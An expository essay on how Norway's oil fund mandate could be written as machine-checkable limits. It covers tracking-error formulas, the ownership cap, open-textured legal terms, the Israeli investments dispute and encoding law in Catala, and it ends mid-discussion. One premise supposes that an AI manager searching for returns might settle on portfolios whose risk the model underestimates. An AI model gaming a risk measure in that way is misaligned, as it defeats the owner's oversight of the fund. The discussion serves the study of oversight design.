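# Machine-checkable investment mandates and independent measurement of compliance

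## How a legislature sets limits for a fund manager

An investment mandate is a binding document that sets a fund manager's goals and limits. Private clients write mandates for the firms that manage their savings, and states write them for the managers of public funds, including the sovereign wealth funds in which some countries save their oil income. The money in such a fund belongs to the whole population, and the legislature acts as owner on its behalf. Legislators decide how much risk the fund may take, but they don't pick shares. They rely on other people and on software to check whether the manager stays within that limit.

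A mandate is machine-checkable to the extent that a program can decide from data about the fund whether the fund complies. Some limits are easy to check this way. For example, a program can check a 10 percent ceiling on the votes a fund holds in any one company by counting shares and dividing. Other limits rest on a forecast, so whether the fund is found to comply depends on who makes the forecast and how.

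Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the oil fund, is a useful example because its main documents are public. The state pays its net cash flow from petroleum into the fund, and the manager invests the money abroad. In the English summary of its 2026 white paper on the fund, the Norwegian government puts the fund's value at NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025 and expects transfers from it to pay for about 27 percent of the central government budget in 2026.

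### From parliament to portfolio

In a 2005 act, the Storting, Norway's parliament, made the Ministry of Finance (Finansdepartementet) responsible for the fund. The Ministry delegated operational management to Norges Bank, the central bank. The terms are in Finansdepartementet's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), which the Ministry has amended many times since. Legally, the Ministry deposits kroner at the central bank, and the bank invests the money abroad in its own name.

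Within Norges Bank, the Executive Board, chaired by the Governor, is responsible for the assignment. The Board appoints the chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management, which buys and sells the securities, and gives that person instructions. It must also add risk limits to the Ministry's, and normally has to show them to the Ministry at least three weeks before adopting them. So the Storting endorses the few choices that matter most for return and risk, the Ministry turns them into an index and a set of limits, the Board adds further limits, and the investment arm chooses securities within those limits.

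The bank must make its investment decisions independently of the Ministry, and politicians are not supposed to direct individual trades. The white paper (Finansdepartementet, 2026) gives two reasons for this independence. Investment decisions require close knowledge of the markets, and political distance supports the fund's standing as a financial investor. Short of changing the mandate or the manager, the owner can therefore control the fund only through limits it sets beforehand and reports it reads afterwards. If the limits are vague, or the manager can influence the figures in the reports, the owner has little control.

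A separate body, the Supervisory Council, oversees Norges Bank for the Storting, Norway's parliament. According to its *Report for 2025* (2026), the Council checks that the bank follows the rules for its activities, approves the accounts, appoints the external auditor, receives the minutes of every Executive Board meeting and reports to the Storting at least once a year. It reviews the processes and documents behind the Board's discretionary judgement, but not the judgement itself. The Council could therefore object if the bank broke a limit or had no proper procedure for measuring one, but not if the bank made a poor investment choice within the limits.

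In autumn 2025, for example, a change passed down this chain. On 4 November the Storting asked the government to review the fund's ethical rules and to suspend decisions on excluding companies in the meantime. Three days later the Ministry issued temporary guidelines, amended the mandate and appointed a committee. The committee, which delivered its report in October 2026, wants the bank to take more responsibility for following up companies in the portfolio, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, 2026). The government has promised a public consultation before it brings the matter back to the Storting.

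### The index, the weights and the checks

A benchmark index is a rule-based portfolio that the owner sets and compares with the fund's holdings and returns. Norway's is 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds. Much of the mandate is already arithmetic, because the Ministry starts from commercial indices by FTSE Russell and Bloomberg and adjusts them by formula. For example, it multiplies the market value of companies in developed European markets by 2.5 and leaves that of American and Canadian companies unchanged. The index also determines most of the fund's results. The Norwegian government attributes about 97 percent of the fund's value to contributed capital and the return on the index.

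The manager may depart from the index within limits. Copying every change the index providers make would require constant, costly trading, and some securities in the index are hard to buy. Finansdepartementet also wants the bank to use the fund's size and long horizon to earn a little more than the index.

The basic measure of a fund's departure from its benchmark index is the active weight, a security's share of the fund minus its share of the index. A company that makes up 2.0 percent of the fund and 1.5 percent of the index has an active weight of plus 0.5 percentage points. The active weight of a security outside the index is its whole share of the fund. Since the fund and the index each add up to 100 percent, the active weights add up to zero, and any overweight is offset by underweights elsewhere.

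Managers can test whether a portfolio would still meet its limits if a proposed order went through (a pre-trade check), and test the portfolio as it stands after trading (a post-trade check). Even a manager with perfect pre-trade checks needs post-trade checks, because a fund can cross a limit without trading. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management*, the fund's largest stake under the 10 percent ceiling carried 9.5 percent of the votes on 30 June 2026. If that company bought back and cancelled slightly more than 5 percent of its shares, all from other owners, the fund would pass 10 percent without placing an order.

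### Expected relative volatility

Anyone with a list of holdings and prices can add up the fund's share of equities or its stake in a company. The limit that Norges Bank Investment Management describes as the most important is of another kind. Expected relative volatility, or expected tracking error, is the forecast annual standard deviation of the fund's return minus the benchmark's return. The Ministry has set the limit at 1.25 percentage points. The formula is

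expected relative volatility = √(52 × a′Σa)

Here a is the vector of active weights, one number for each security. Σ is the covariance matrix of weekly returns, a square table with the variance of each security's return on the diagonal and, elsewhere, a number for how strongly two securities move together. In a single week, the fund's return minus the index return is the sum of each active weight times that security's return, and the variance of this sum is a′Σa. If the differences in separate weeks are uncorrelated, their variances add up over the year, which gives the factor 52. The square root converts the variance to percentage points of return. Norges Bank also calculates the figure from weekly returns.

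For example, suppose a fund holds 1 percentage point more than the index in one company, 1 point less in another, and matches the index everywhere else. The weekly standard deviation is 4 percent for the first share and 3 percent for the second, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Then a′Σa is 0.01² × (0.04² + 0.03² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.03), or 0.00000013, and expected relative volatility is 0.26 percentage points. If the correlation were 0.9 instead, the same positions would give an expected relative volatility of 0.13 percentage points.

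The fund made no trades between those two answers. The active weights come from the fund's books, while Σ is a forecast that the bank makes from past prices, using a method the Ministry must approve. The example also helps to explain why, as Norges Bank notes, deviations between asset classes use up more of the limit than deviations within them. Two shares tend to rise and fall together, so much of the effect of overweighting one and underweighting the other cancels out. Less of it cancels out between shares and bonds.

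A figure of 1.25 means that the fund's return should differ from the index return by more than 1.25 percentage points in only one year out of three, because about two thirds of outcomes in a normal distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean. At the end of 2025, 1.25 percent of the fund's value was about NOK 266 billion. When the gap exceeds 1.25 points, it may be much larger, in either direction, and this would not by itself be a breach. The Ministry's wording is also fairly soft: the bank must arrange its management "with a view to" the forecast staying at or below 1.25.

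The 1.25 limit controls how much the manager may add to or change the benchmark's risk, but it does not cap the fund's losses. Norges Bank (2015) pointed out in a letter to the Ministry that the mandate restricts risk relative to the benchmark and sets no limit on total risk, which had been around 10 percent a year over the preceding three years. A fund that copied the index exactly would have an expected relative volatility of zero and could still lose a quarter of its value in a market crash. The Storting accepted that much larger risk when it endorsed the fund's share of equities.

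The bank stays well within the limit. The reported figure was 0.4 percentage points at the end of 2025 and 0.3 on 30 June 2026. The figure can change substantially without any decision by the manager. In *Management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Norges Bank attributed a rise from 0.33 to 0.49 between the start of 2020 and 19 March that year to a collapse in listed property shares.

Realised tracking error is a separate figure, calculated from past returns. Norges Bank Investment Management's *GIPS manual 2025* (2025) defines it as the standard deviation of monthly differences between the fund's and the index's returns, multiplied by the square root of 12. It needs no model of the future, but it shows a portfolio's risk only after any losses have occurred. A forecast can show that risk beforehand, which is presumably why the Ministry limits the forecast even though it depends on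 a model.

### Artificial intelligence in the fund

So far, people make the fund's investment decisions. Reuters, in *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*, reported on 24 March 2026 that about half of the fund's 700 employees write their own tools with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. They use the tools mainly to gather information, whether to monitor the 7,000 companies in the portfolio for risks, prepare for company meetings or simulate a contract negotiation. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, said that in time the fund would let some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) make limited decisions while people monitor them. It does not do so yet because the tools still make errors. AI comes closest to making decisions in trading, where the fund uses it to analyse when to trade and when to wait, which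 helps lower transaction costs.

Six weeks later the chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, appeared before the Storting's finance committee. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), he told the committee that all 680 employees use AI daily and that trading costs had fallen by 30 percent between 2023 and 2025, a saving of NOK 4.8 billion. AI was one of several measures behind that saving. He also cited a productivity gain of more than 20 percent, based on a survey in which employees reported on their own use. These numbers are better evidence of how widely the staff use AI than of how well it works. Digi.no reported in *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (October 2026) that the fund's AI group had drawn 119 applicants.

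Parliament currently gets most of its information about the risk of AI in the fund from the organisation that uses it, because Norges Bank's Supervisory Council passes on the assessment made by the bank's investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management. The investment arm treats AI as an operational risk like any other and rates it moderate, with considerable uncertainty about the rating. It lists data quality, development and dependence on outside companies as weak points. The Council has asked questions about these risks and its Permanent Committee has requested a presentation, but none of the three reviews planned for 2026 is about AI.

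### Seven premises

Plans to give an AI agent authority over some of the fund's decisions have been announced, but without a date. The Storting's limits will have to bind that agent too. Under one proposal for ensuring this, the owner would write every limit as a formal specification, a statement exact enough for a program to decide from given data whether the fund meets it. The owner would also arrange independent measurement, in which the values are calculated by a party whose code, data, parameters and appointment the manager does not control. The manager could then trade freely within the limits, and others could check its compliance without following its reasoning. That would be very useful with an AI manager, whose reasoning may be hard to follow.

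The proposal works only if seven things are true.

1. The owner can state the limits exactly. Norges Bank, in *Hearing on new rules for the management of the Government Pension Fund*, asked for as much when it told the Ministry that its limits must be "relevant, unambiguous and measurable". The ceiling on votes qualifies. The bank's duty to give weight to the fiscal strength of the states whose bonds it buys is harder to turn into a test.

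2. The code says what the legislature decided. The Storting debates a white paper, the Ministry drafts a legal text and a programmer writes the check, and the meaning can shift at each step. The Ministry requires the bank to count derivatives by their underlying economic exposure, for instance, and somebody has to choose the calculation.

3. The check can stop an order in time. A correct answer that arrives after the trade can only help with the repair.

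4. Someone other than the manager computes the figures. Otherwise a manager close to a limit has both a motive to find a lower number and the means to produce it.

5. The figures track the risk that the owner had in mind. An independent party can calculate the wrong quantity with complete honesty. The Ministry already allows for this, since it obliges the Executive Board to add limits for risks that expected relative volatility has tended to miss.

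6. All this still holds when the manager is an AI. A system that searches through millions of portfolios for the best return under a risk limit may settle on those whose risk the model most underestimates, without anyone having intended it.

7. Breaches and rule changes stay under the owner's authority. The Ministry reviews the 1.25 limit every four years and has left it alone since 2016. If the manager could move that number, or excuse its own breaches of it, exact wording and independent figures would protect nobody.

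## Which mandate limits a machine can decide

The first of the seven premises is that the owner can state its limits exactly. The Norwegian fund is a good test, because Norges Bank Investment Management publishes a table of the fund's limits and its position against each at 31 December 2025. The table has 50 limits, eight from the Ministry of Finance and 42 from Norges Bank's Executive Board. Every limit contains a number, so a program could check them all if it had the right figure to compare with each number, though getting that figure is often the hard part.

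### Fifty limits, sorted by what they need

A machine can check some limits using only a list of holdings and prices. Others also need a credit rating or other classification, an appraiser's estimate of what a building is worth, or a forecast from a statistical model. If the 50 limits are sorted by the hardest input each one needs, about 15 depend on holdings and prices alone, 7 on a classification, 25 on appraised values and 3 on a model. Some could reasonably go in a different group. Limits on types of property, for example, need both an appraisal and a classification.

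| What a program needs | Limit | Position at 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings and prices | Equity portfolio, 60–80% of the fund | 71.2% |
| | Securities lending, at most 20% of the fund | 7.5% |
| Outside classifications | Bonds rated below BBB-, at most 5% of fixed income | 1.0% |
| | Voting shares in one listed company, at most 10%, real estate companies exempt | 9.7% |
| Appraised values | Unlisted real estate, at most 7% of the fund | 1.8% |
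| | Retail property, 0–30% of unlisted real estate | 35.0% |
| A statistical model | Expected relative volatility, at most 1.25 percentage points | 0.4 |
| | Expected shortfall, at most 3.75% | 1.0% |
| Judgement | No borrowing with a view to more exposure to risky assets | No figure |
| | Weight to the fiscal strength of governments that issue bonds | No figure |

The two judgement clauses come from the text of the mandate. They are not in the published table because they set no numerical limit, so anyone who read only the table would think the mandate more exact than it is.

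Checking half of the 50 limits requires appraisals of unlisted property or renewable energy projects, although these assets make up only 2.2 percent of the fund. Appraisals also affect the check of every limit stated as a share of the whole fund, but only slightly. If the appraisers had valued every unlisted asset a fifth too high, the true equity share would be 71.5 percent instead of 71.2.

Retail property is the only one of the 50 figures outside its limit, at 35.0 percent against a maximum of 30. A program would detect this but could not determine from the table whether the manager bought too many shops, offices lost value or the Board lowered the limit. No footnote explains the figure. Another row gives the largest investment with a single property partner as 0.5 percent of the fund. The limit is 1 percent for logistics property and 0.5 percent for other sectors, so the fund may have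 used half of its limit or all of it, depending on the sector.

Wording can also differ between documents. The published table describes the fund's liquidity reserve as treasury bonds from five countries. Norges Bank's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, which contains the Board's limits for the fund's chief executive, also counts bonds issued by the European Union. Programmers working from different documents would therefore write different checks, though the difference probably has no effect now, since the reserve was 12.0 percent against a minimum of 7.5.

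The model limits become exact once somebody has specified the model. Expected shortfall is the average amount by which the fund trails its index in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. If the gap between the two returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero, expected shortfall would be 2.34 times expected relative volatility. A fund at the Ministry's volatility limit of 1.25 percent would then have an expected shortfall of 2.9 percent, well below the Board's cap of 3.75 percent. So the Board's cap adds a constraint only when the model forecasts large losses relative to the index more often than a normal distribution would. The Board, not the Ministry, approves the method for calculating expected shortfall.

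### The equity share as an exact condition

In the mandate, Finansdepartementet requires the equity portfolio to make up between 60 and 80 percent of the fund. The bank must use net market value and count derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, at their underlying economic exposure. For a program, the condition is

0.60 ≤ (S + D) / V ≤ 0.80

Here S is the market value of the shares in the equity portfolio. D is the value of the shares the fund is exposed to through derivatives, counted as negative where the fund gains when the price falls. V is the net market value of the whole fund.

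D needs the most care. Suppose a fund worth 1,000 holds shares worth 770 and call options on further shares now worth 40. A call option gives the fund the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If the program counts all 40, the equity share is 81 percent and the fund is outside its limit. Traders usually weight an option by its delta, the amount the option's price moves when the share price moves by one krone. With a delta of 0.5, the options count as 20 and the equity share is 79 percent. Delta is probably the better reading of "economic exposure", but the Ministry's sentence doesn't mention it.

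A programmer would have to settle several other points before the condition could run:

- Which securities belong in S. The equity portfolio may contain listed shares, listed securities equivalent to shares, depositary receipts, and unlisted companies whose board has expressed an intention to list. Somebody has to decide what is equivalent, which marketplaces count as "recognised" and what counts as expressing an intention.
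- Which prices and exchange rates to use. Stock exchanges close at different hours, and some shares have no usable price. For example, the fund may keep the Russian shares it held on 28 February 2022 until it has sold them.
- What "net" deducts, such as loans, unsettled trades and collateral.
- Where the other side of a derivative goes. A futures contract on a share index adds exposure to shares for almost no money up front. Unless the program subtracts the same amount from cash or bonds, the parts of the fund add up to more than 100 percent.
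- When the condition must hold. It could apply at every moment, each evening or at the end of each month.
- Whether exactly 60 or 80 percent passes, and to how many decimals.

The Ministry wrote another clause of the same mandate more exactly. It requires the index to return towards its 70 percent equity share if the actual share differs from it by more than two percentage points on the last trading day of a month. That clause specifies the quantity, the threshold and the day. The looser clause does little harm while the fund's equity share is 71.2 percent, because no reasonable reading of it would change that figure by nine points.

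### The cap on voting shares as an exact condition

Under the second condition, the bank may not own more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any one company. Listed and unlisted real estate companies are exempt, and so are unlisted companies in renewable energy infrastructure. For every company outside the exemptions, a program must check that

n / N ≤ 0.10

where n is the number of voting shares the bank owns and N is the number of voting shares in the company. With the largest stake at 9.7 percent, small differences in definition can decide the answer.

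The result depends first on whose shares count toward the cap. The present clause applies to "the Bank", while an earlier English text, the Ministry of Finance's *Management mandate for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2010, with amendments up to 2017), applied the cap to the fund's equity portfolio. Norges Bank also owns shares outside the fund. According to its Supervisory Council, the country's foreign exchange reserves have a strategic equity share of 20 percent, and the fund's investment arm manages that portfolio. Read literally, the present clause would add those shares to the fund's own, but the published table describes the cap as a limit on the equity portfolio. If the fund held 9.7 percent of a company and the reserves held another 0.4 percent, the holdings would breach the cap only if they were added together.

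N also needs a definition, because a company that has bought back its own shares may still hold them. If a company has issued 100 voting shares and holds 4 of them itself, a stake of 9.7 shares is 9.7 percent of all the shares but 10.1 percent of those the company does not hold. The Norwegian Government's *Management Mandate for the Government Pension Fund Norway*, which covers a smaller sister fund, leaves a company's own shares out of the calculation, but the oil fund's mandate has no such sentence.

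Counting shares and counting votes can give very different results. Suppose a company has 100 A shares with ten votes each and 900 B shares with one vote each. An investor with 95 A shares has 9.5 percent of the voting shares but half of the votes. The Ministry wrote "voting shares", so a program that applies the wording literally would allow this stake, even though the cap is presumably meant to stop the fund from controlling companies.

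Lending raises a similar difficulty, since a borrower normally receives legal title to the shares and the votes that go with them. The clause doesn't specify whether shares on loan still count as owned. It also doesn't mention contracts for difference, which pay the fund the change in a share's price without giving it the share. The rule that derivatives count at their underlying exposure applies only to the limits on asset shares, so a program that follows the text would leave these contracts out. Their gross exposure was 5.1 percent of the fund at the end of 2025. The programmer would also need to know whether to count a parent and its listed subsidiary as one company or two.

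The real estate exemption matters most. The Board has its own ceiling of 30 percent for stakes in listed real estate companies, and the fund's largest such stake was 25.2 percent. If that company stopped counting as a real estate company, the fund's stake would be two and a half times the legal maximum, even if the fund had not traded. The mandate defines real estate as a main business for unlisted investments but gives no test for listed companies. Its rules on oil are more thorough. The Ministry excludes companies by their code in an industry classification and lets the fund keep a company's shares for twelve months after its code changes.

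The same remedy would make the real estate clause exact, but it would also give the classification's publisher some power over what the fund may own. The Ministry has already accepted that trade-off for emerging markets, where Bloomberg's country list determines which bonds count towards the 5 percent limit. It hasn't named a provider for credit ratings, and the bank may use its own ratings if it documents them.

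### Aims and purposes

Some of the numerical limits are less strict than the published table suggests. The table gives "Maximum 5 percent" for bonds below investment grade, but the Ministry of Finance's 2017 English wording requires Norges Bank to organise its management "with the aim that" such bonds stay at or below 5 percent. The current Norwegian text has an equivalent phrase, as does the clause on expected relative volatility. Norges Bank also uses the phrase for expected shortfall, the liquidity reserve and holdings of a single low-rated issuer. The cap on voting shares does not include this phrase.

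The phrase changes what counts as a breach. Suppose a market panic lifts a fund's expected relative volatility from 0.4 to 1.3, above the limit of 1.25, while its manager makes no trades. The manager has arguably done its duty. Another manager might hold the figure at 1.24 every day, knowing that any ordinary disturbance will push it over. The fund passes each daily check, but it is hard to believe that this manager is aiming to stay within the limit. A program can compare the figure with 1.25, but the duty concerns how the manager arranges its work.

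The softer wording makes sense because a hard limit on a forecast could force the fund to trade in a crisis, when trading costs most. The Board's clause on expected shortfall therefore requires the chief executive to recommend measures promptly if extreme volatility threatens to cause a breach, and leaves the decision to the Board.

Whether a loan complies with the leverage clause depends on its purpose. The fund may borrow to manage its investments efficiently, but "not with a view to" increasing its exposure to risky assets. Suppose it borrows a billion kroner on Monday, buys shares, and repays the loan on Thursday when the money from a bond sale arrives. The loan was allowed if the manager borrowed to avoid a hurried and expensive bond sale, but not if the manager expected shares to rise on Tuesday and wanted more of them. The holdings, prices and payments are the same in both cases, so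 no calculation on the portfolio can distinguish them. An investigator could look for evidence of the purpose in emails and minutes.

A third kind of clause sets a standard but no way to measure it. The 2017 text required the unlisted real estate portfolio to be "well diversified geographically, across sectors and individual properties". Most people would agree that a portfolio of one office tower fails this test and that a portfolio of a thousand buildings of different types on three continents passes it. Informed people will disagree about portfolios between those extremes.

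### Open texture

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why legal wording leaves some cases undecided. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the word does not settle whether the rule covers a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this open texture, a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A term has open texture if its wording does not settle new cases, so that applying it to them needs judgement.

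Hart traced the problem to two limits on lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they would want in the unforeseen cases. When the toy car arrives, somebody has to weigh quiet in the park against the children's pleasure, because the lawmakers never did.

"Real estate company" is open-textured in this sense. A firm that owns office blocks and collects rent is a clear case, but a hotel chain or an owner of data centres is borderline. Definitions reduce this uncertainty without removing it. If the Ministry defined a real estate company as one that gets more than half its revenue from rent, somebody would still have to decide whether a hotel guest pays rent.

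Many of the gaps in the two written-out conditions are easier to close, because closing them does not require predicting the future. The Ministry could say in one sentence whether the equity share must hold every evening, or whether the bank's reserves count towards the ownership cap. The leverage clause has a different problem, since the word "purpose" is clear enough but the purpose itself is hard to prove.

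Hart saw open texture as more than a defect, because a lawmaker who fixes a rule's meaning completely gains certainty but decides future cases without knowing what they will look like. Where cases vary too much for that, he noted, legislatures often set a general standard, such as a "fair rate", and leave an expert body to turn it into specific rules. The Ministry does something similar when it instructs the Executive Board to set its own limits.

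### The Israeli investments

The fund's holdings in Israel show how much can depend on such standards. Until November 2025, its ethical guidelines included some almost mechanical criteria. For example, the bank could exclude a mining company or power producer that earned at least 30 percent of its income from thermal coal or extracted more than 20 million tonnes of it a year. The test for conduct was whether there was an "unacceptable risk" that a company contributed to abuses such as serious violations of people's rights in war. Fjose, Høiseth-Gilje and Lunde (2024), in *Undersøkelse av etterlevelse av rammeverk for observasjon og utelukkelse*, attribute the looser wording partly to the difficulty of defining a threshold. Somebody must also show a link between the company's business and the violation.

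The Council on Ethics, a separate body that advised the bank on exclusions, had to judge that link company by company. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Council considered whether the violation depended on the company's activities, whether the link was likely to continue, and whether the contribution was, for instance, only sporadic. *The work under the various criteria*, also by the Council, reports that it assessed some 65 companies under the war and conflict criterion in 2024, almost all because of links to the West Bank and Gaza. It recommended excluding two over their business in the West Bank. The bank's Board then assessed each recommendation itself. By the Supervisory Council's count, the Board departed from the recommendation in 5 of 28 conduct cases between January 2023 and October 2025.

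In 2024 the Supervisory Council commissioned a review from the consultancy Menon Economics. Fjose and colleagues interviewed the bank, the Ministry and the Council on Ethics, and compared the answers with internal documents and correspondence. They concluded that the bank's procedures for excluding companies and approving markets matched the mandate and that the bank followed them, and proposed no changes. The Supervisory Council has since cited the review as a finding that the bank was complying with its mandate on the Israeli investments, but the consultants were asked to assess procedures, not individual Israeli holdings.

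On 5 August 2025 the Ministry asked for a new assessment of the Israeli investments by 20 August, according to European Pensions' *Norway urges GPFG to review Israeli investments* (2025). The same day, the fund's management decided to dismiss its three external managers in Israel, and later that month it announced that it had sold several smaller Israeli companies. The guidelines had not changed, and the Supervisory Council wanted to know why nobody had told it during the 2024 review about the bank's "apparently greater room for manoeuvre" to sell companies because of risk and to act without a recommendation from the Council on Ethics.

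In Norges Bank's letter of 31 October 2025, *Oppfølging av SPUs investeringer i Israel*, the Board replied that its interpretation of the rules had not changed. It also thought, in hindsight, that the fund should have dismissed the external managers earlier. The bank admitted to the Council that it may have explained its use of discretion poorly.

The 2024 review had described this power. Fjose and colleagues reported that by the end of 2023 the fund had sold holdings in more than 500 companies because of environmental, social or governance risk. The bank did this without publishing the names and without the documentation that an ethical exclusion required. They also wrote that the bank could sell if geopolitical change raised a company's financial risk. Even with this description, the Council did not realise how far the power reached. The same rules allowed the bank to keep its Israeli shares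 and external managers, and later to sell some of the shares and dismiss the managers. Both courses could defensibly be called compliant, so that verdict gave the owner little idea of what the manager would do.

The Council then asked whether the bank could develop something closer to a "mechanical response" for such situations, because decisions based on judgement are hard to predict or verify. Norges Bank answered that a large fund benefits from clear rules where they are suitable, but needs some flexibility in a less stable world. Its monitoring system already triggers further analysis automatically when indicators for war and conflict show raised risk, but people decide what to do with the result.

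The exclusion rule is much easier to check for now. Since November 2025 the fund may not hold companies excluded under the old guidelines, and a program can test that by comparing names with a list. While new exclusions are suspended, nobody can add a company to the list on ethical grounds. The duty meant to cover new situations is vaguer. The Ministry has told the investment arm to practise "enhanced due diligence" where conditions in a country may change quickly, for instance because of armed conflict, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway pension funds ethical investment policy placed on hold by parliament*.

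### A statute that prescribes the index

Congress left much less room in the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement savings plan for US federal employees and members of the armed forces. Section 8438 of title 5 of the United States Code requires the board that runs the plan to choose a commonly recognised index of American shares and design the plan's main stock fund to replicate it. As far as practicable, each share's percentage of the fund must equal its percentage of the index by market value, which means active weights of zero. A program given the fund's and the index's percentages can check this in seconds. The statute also bars the board and other government agencies from voting the shares.

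The board has to use judgement when it chooses the index. The index must be a "reasonably complete representation" of the American stock market, a phrase that is open to interpretation. The board picked the S&P 500, and a committee at the index company decides which companies belong to it. The choice can also become political, as it did for the plan's international fund. In 2017 the board decided to move that fund to a broader index that included Chinese companies. It postponed the move in 2020 after objections from senators and the Trump administration, and in 2023 it chose an index without mainland China or Hong Kong. In each of those years, a comparison of the fund's holdings with the index in force could have shown no breach.

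A rule like this would have prevented the Supervisory Council's surprise, because the manager would have had to hold every Israeli company in the index. It would also have ended the risk-based sales. Those sales have added a total of 0.44 percent to the fund's return since 2012, according to fund figures cited by Fjose and colleagues. Losing that gain would be a small cost for a rule anyone can check, and the extra trading would probably cost more.

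### Exact substitutes for vague clauses

A supporter of machine-checkable mandates can reply that the owner need not copy an index. The owner can keep the manager's freedom and replace each vague clause with an exact proxy, a measurable condition that stands in for what the clause means. Norway has done this with real estate. The Ministry's mandate no longer requires the portfolio to be "well diversified", but it still obliges the Board to set limits on countries, sectors, development projects and debt. The Board's limits include ranges of 30–70 percent for North America, 20–60 percent for Europe and 20–60 percent for offices.

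These ranges are easy to check once the appraisals are in, and the manager cannot reinterpret them, but they miss some of what the old clause covered. A portfolio with 60 percent of its value in London and 40 percent in New York, made up of 60 percent offices, 30 percent shops and 10 percent warehouses, meets every regional and sector range, yet few people would call it well diversified. The old clause also mentioned individual properties, and the Board has set no ceiling on the share of the portfolio in one building. Instead, it must approve any investment above 2.5 billion dollars, which requires judgement. The ranges can also be too strict. The fund has 35.0 percent in shops, above the limit of 30 percent, but hardly anyone would say that exceeding the limit made its property portfolio undiversified.

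Proxies for aims have the same weakness. The owner could replace "with the aim that" with a ban on any trade that raises expected relative volatility once it exceeds 1.0. The ban would catch the manager who stays at 1.24 but not the one whose volatility rises to 1.3 in a market panic. But it would also block a purchase that slightly raises expected volatility while reducing a risk the model doesn't measure.

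Fjose and colleagues raise the idea of making withdrawals from countries for geopolitical reasons more rule-based. Fixed rules could make a withdrawal look less like a political choice by the government of the day. But they could also make the fund as a whole look more political, and limit how it can respond to a crisis that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

The Board's leverage clause suggests that adding an exact limit to a vague one is better than replacing the vague one. Borrowing must either be necessary to keep transaction costs low or belong to ordinary portfolio management, and it may never exceed 5 percent of the combined value of the shares and bonds. A program can enforce the cap however generously the manager interprets the permitted purposes, but people have to enforce the purpose requirement, which forbids even a 2 percent loan if it is taken out to speculate. Leverage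 was 0.1 percent at the end of 2025.

This works well for leverage, because a large abuse would show up in the number, but less well where the owner cares about something that hardly affects the size of any position. The sale of a few small Israeli companies, for example, caused months of correspondence between the bank and its supervisors but would barely have changed any of the 50 figures in the table.

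## Turning the text of a mandate into code

Once the owner has settled what a limit means, somebody has to write the program that checks it. The second premise of the proposal is that this program enforces what the legislature decided. Someone who calls such a program correct may be making any of three claims:

- The program meets its formal specification.
- The specification matches the legal text.
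- The text matches what the legislators intended.

A mathematical proof can show only that a program matches its specification. For the cap on voting shares, the specification is n / N ≤ 0.10, and a programmer can prove that the program accepts every portfolio that meets this condition and rejects all others. This is called formal verification, and it covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. It is possible because the program and the specification are both mathematical objects.

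Lawyers must decide whether, under the legal text, N includes shares that a company has bought back, and a program with no bugs can still use the wrong N. Even a faithful specification can miss the intent of the mandate, as in the earlier example of two share classes, where a stake that passes the check carries half of the votes.

### Rules, exceptions and priority

Drafters of laws usually start with the general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes pages later, while programmers tend to list the special cases first and finish with a rule for everything else. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) illustrates this with section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profits from selling a home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit from income tax if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b) then caps the exemption at $250,000,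 raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and denies the exemption to anyone who has used it in the past two years.

Code in Catala, a programming language designed for legal texts, follows the order of the law. Each rule has a precondition, a conclusion and any exceptions. If the precondition holds and no exception applies, the conclusion follows. When several rules apply at once, a ranking determines which one takes precedence. Logicians call this prioritised default logic. The programmer can write each piece of code beside the paragraph it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two.

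The oil fund's ownership cap has the same structure, with a general limit, the Ministry's exemptions and the Executive Board's own ceiling for some of the exempt companies. In simplified pseudocode:

```
for each company c:

rule A (Ministry):
    limit(c) = 10 percent

rule B (Ministry), exception to A:
    if real_estate(c)
       or (renewable_energy(c) and not listed(c))
    then limit(c) = none

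rule C (Executive Board), exception to B:
    if real_estate(c) and listed(c)
    then limit(c) = 30 percent

breach(c) if limit(c) is a number
    and n(c) / N(c) > limit(c)
```

For a car manufacturer, only rule A applies and the limit is 10 percent. For a listed real estate company, the conditions of all three rules hold. C outranks B, which outranks A, so the limit is 30 percent.

If the encoder had made B and C exceptions to A without ranking them, a listed real estate company would have two different limits. A Catala program stops with an error when exceptions contradict each other or when no rule covers a case, according to *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a tool for testing Catala programs automatically. Stopping is inconvenient, but it is better than silently applying one of the limits.

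The pseudocode has a subtler fault in that it combines the two authorities' rules in one check. If the fund owned 31 percent of a listed real estate company, the program would correctly report a breach, but the fund would have broken only the Board's limit, because the Ministry's exemption would still apply. An auditor checking compliance with the Ministry's mandate would get the wrong answer. Running the two authorities' rules as separate checks would fix this.

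Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the core steps of translating a Catala program into simpler code preserve its meaning. This proof helps connect the program to the specification, but it has no bearing on whether a hotel chain is a real estate company. That term is open-textured, so somebody still has to supply a yes or no for the input real_estate(c). Writing the rules out in code can still expose mistakes. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software.

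### When people encode the same law

In late 2020, researchers in Australia asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the country's Copyright Act. In the first week, they worked separately on four exceptions to copyright, such as those for research and parody. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the key terms before encoding other sections. The average overlap between two coders' terms rose from 4 percent in the first week to 58 percent in the second, but the overlap between their complete rules rose only from 0 to 1 percent. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites the experiment as evidence that coders diverge unless they agree on key terms first.

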